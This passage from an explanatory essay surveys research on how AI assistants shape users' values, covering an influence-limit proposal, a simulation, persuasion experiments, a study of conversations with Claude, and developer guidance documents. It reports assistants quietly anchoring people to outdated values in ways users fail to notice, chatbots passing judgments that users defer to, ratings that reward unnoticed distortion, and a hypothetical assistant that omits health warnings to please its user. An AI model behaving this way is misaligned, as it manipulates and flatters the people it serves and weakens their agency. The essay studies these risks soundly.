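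Bounded influence compares the person with a baseline, such as how she would have developed with minimal intervention. It limits the distance between the two at each moment and the sum of those distances over time. The first limit restricts how far she may be from the baseline, however slowly she got there, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. Under the second limit, a lasting change adds to the sum at every step. Suppose Helen's attachment to friendship would stay at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system helps her reach 0.5. She is then 0.3 from the baseline every week, so the sum passes a limit of 10 in the thirty-fourth week, even if her values never move again.

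So the condition restricts a good influence as much as a manipulator. A move from 0.2 to 0.5 counts equally against the limit whether Helen has come to see something or has merely given in. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline where a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that an AI tutor might be better compared with a human one. They leave others to choose the baseline, the measure of distance and the limits, and those choices will largely determine which changes the system is allowed to bring about.

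One could strengthen the test of reflective endorsement by asking the person again after telling her how the system influenced her and what else she might have come to value. Bob might think differently about his new interests if he learned that the system had encouraged them because they made him easier to please. The test would fail if he had also learned to treat every such explanation as part of the conspiracy.

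### Assistants that hold people to their old values

A system can also do harm by keeping people as they are. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind modelled what might happen if everybody had a personal assistant that remembered their values while society kept changing. They simulated 1,000 people and represented each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space.

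The model has three main quantities: the values V that a person holds, the assistant's record M of those values, and the values E that would serve her best in present circumstances. At each step, the assistant updates its record:

new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

Here λ is how quickly the assistant learns. Leaving out the influence of friends and some random variation, the person changes as well:

change in V = α × (M − V) + *w* × (E − V)

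The first term pulls her values back towards the assistant's record of them, which is always somewhat out of date. The second is her own learning from experience, at rate *w*. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but explain that it measures how much the assistant influences her when it acts on that record.

If circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, her values settle at a fixed distance behind:

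lag = *v* × (α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

With their default learning rate of 0.05 for the person and a speed of 0.002 per step, the formula gives:

| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Person's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

At the default settings (second row), the assistant doubles her lag. Stronger influence makes the lag six times as large, but most of the increase disappears if the assistant learns faster.

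She has little chance of noticing. The distance between her values and the assistant's record of them is *v*/λ, or 0.02 in the first three rows, however much influence the assistant has. People in the model use their assistants less when the record fits them badly, but at that distance the probability of use is still about 99.8 percent. The assistant seems to know her well because its influence has kept her values close to its record. In one simulation, the best values for the circumstances suddenly moved by 1.5. People with weakly influential assistants (α = 0.1) adapted quickly, while those with strongly influential ones (α = 0.5) stayed far from the new best values and kept using their assistants heavily.

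Much of this follows from the assumptions. If an assistant pulls people towards their past, they will adapt more slowly. An assistant that carried out Helen's requests without affecting what she wanted would have an α of 0 and cause no lag in her values. The useful part of the model is its description of how the harm could stay hidden. In a mild case, an assistant that remembers ten years of client dinners could keep suggesting more, making Helen a little less likely to wonder what else she could do with an evening.

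The model also assumes that people ought to follow every change in E. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a lag would protect people if their society were drifting towards contempt for human rights. They propose that an assistant should relax its pull when a person's values no longer suit her circumstances. This works well in the simulation because it contains the correct values. A real assistant would need some other sign that she ought to change, and it could mistake a passing fashion for progress.

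### Influence in experiments and in real conversations

Simulations can't establish how much assistants actually influence people. Tomašev and colleagues cite three experiments on the question. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4 percent of the time when it had basic demographic information about the people it was debating. Costello and colleagues (2024) reported that brief conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

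The third result is the best evidence here that the influence can last, and it is Bob's story in reverse. But it concerns beliefs that evidence can correct, and people may hold their values more or less firmly than those beliefs. We can welcome the effect because we think the conspiracy theories are false. If a conversation weakened someone's attachment to her religion by 20 percent, we couldn't judge from that figure alone whether to welcome the change.

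*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens outside experiments, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. To protect users' privacy, one version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations and another classified the rest. The classifier used a four-level scale from none to severe, and more than 95 percent of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's.

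They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a person: by distorting her beliefs about reality, by leading her to value judgments that are not authentically hers, or by leading her to act against her values. Because transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, they measured how far the user handed moral questions over to Claude. Someone who regularly asks whether she is a good person would count as a moderate case, and someone who trusts only Claude's ethical guidance as a severe one.

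Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have between 10,000 and 100,000 conversations of this second kind daily. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

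Sharma and colleagues examined 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments. Most often, Claude had judged someone's character, for example by calling a user's partner toxic or manipulative. Users nearly always asked for these judgments, with questions such as "am I wrong", and rarely disputed them.

In the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no case where a user's value judgments had demonstrably become distorted. They did find signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back regretting it and saying things like "it wasn't me". But this method can detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognizes it and mentions it in the same conversation. Helen needed decades to conclude that she had been wrong about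 status, so a search of one week's conversations would hardly have detected her mistake.

The measure may also count some good advice as a danger. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and the classifier gives its lowest rating when Claude helps a user clarify her own values without imposing a judgment. But if values are fallible, someone who asks whether she has treated her sister badly may need to hear that she has. In a transcript, a user who accepts a sound answer can look much the same as a user who submits to a bad one. Her reasons for accepting the answer and her willingness to disagree would be better evidence of which she did.

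The study is also relevant to the worry about rewarding satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 further conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was below average when users showed signs of distorted actions or value judgments, probably because those signs often included regret. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings to influence they notice and regret, but not to influence that leaves them convinced.

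These comparisons don't show that users liked the distortion itself, because nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. The comparisons also don't show that training must make matters worse. The researchers also tested a preference model, the program that scores answers when developers train a chatbot on human ratings. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each, and picked the ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing answers this way didn't reduce the share that were disempowering, or increase it much.

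### What developers ask of their models

Besides using ratings, developers can tell a model how to treat the people it serves. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, within the company's limits, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what those people value. When instructions don't cover a situation, models should use their own judgment.

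Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". A new section of the spec explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what someone intends and prefers.

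If instructions are signals of what a person values, they can sometimes be misleading, so the revised guidance accounts for mistakes in them that a strictly obedient assistant would ignore. It still doesn't allow a model to overrule Helen because the model thinks friendship is better for her. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it wants models to follow a chain of command of instructions from the company, developers and users, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

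Alice's assistant can't decide which of her two requests to follow from a ranking of OpenAI, developers and users alone, since both requests come from her. It has to judge whether she foresaw this evening when she asked it to refuse, and whether she has changed her mind or is just hungry. It also has to decide how much weight to give old memories. If it gives them too much, it may hold her to values she has outgrown, as the assistants in the simulation did.

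Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regards the new Model Spec as close to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they do little to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully follow the revised guidance.

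Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats dependence on AI as a matter of idealized preferences, that is, whether a person would on reflection endorse relying on Claude in a particular way. Maya would presumably be happy to rely on it to convert a recipe to metric units. She might feel differently about having it write every message to her boyfriend, as some people in Sharma's study did after sending messages that an AI had written.

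To apply this test, Claude has to predict what someone would think on reflection, so it has to decide how much reflection to imagine. The constitution deliberately leaves much to this kind of judgment. In a passage that Tomašev and colleagues quote, it says that rules "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgment can adapt to new ones. But it is harder for an outsider to check whether a model has correctly predicted someone's reflective judgment than whether it has followed her instructions.

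OpenAI's guidance starts from what a person asks for, and Anthropic's test starts from what they would approve of after thinking about it. The two will often agree, even when something has gone wrong. Suppose Alice has used her assistant for two years and now eats fast food without guilt. She asks for a burger, and would endorse the request if she thought it over. If the assistant eased her guilt by telling her that fast food was harmless, it was dishonest, and rules about honesty could catch that. If it stopped mentioning her health because she was happier that way, it said nothing false. To find the mistake, someone would have to check what Alice first asked for and what the assistant had since left out, then ask her whether she would have wanted to hear it.
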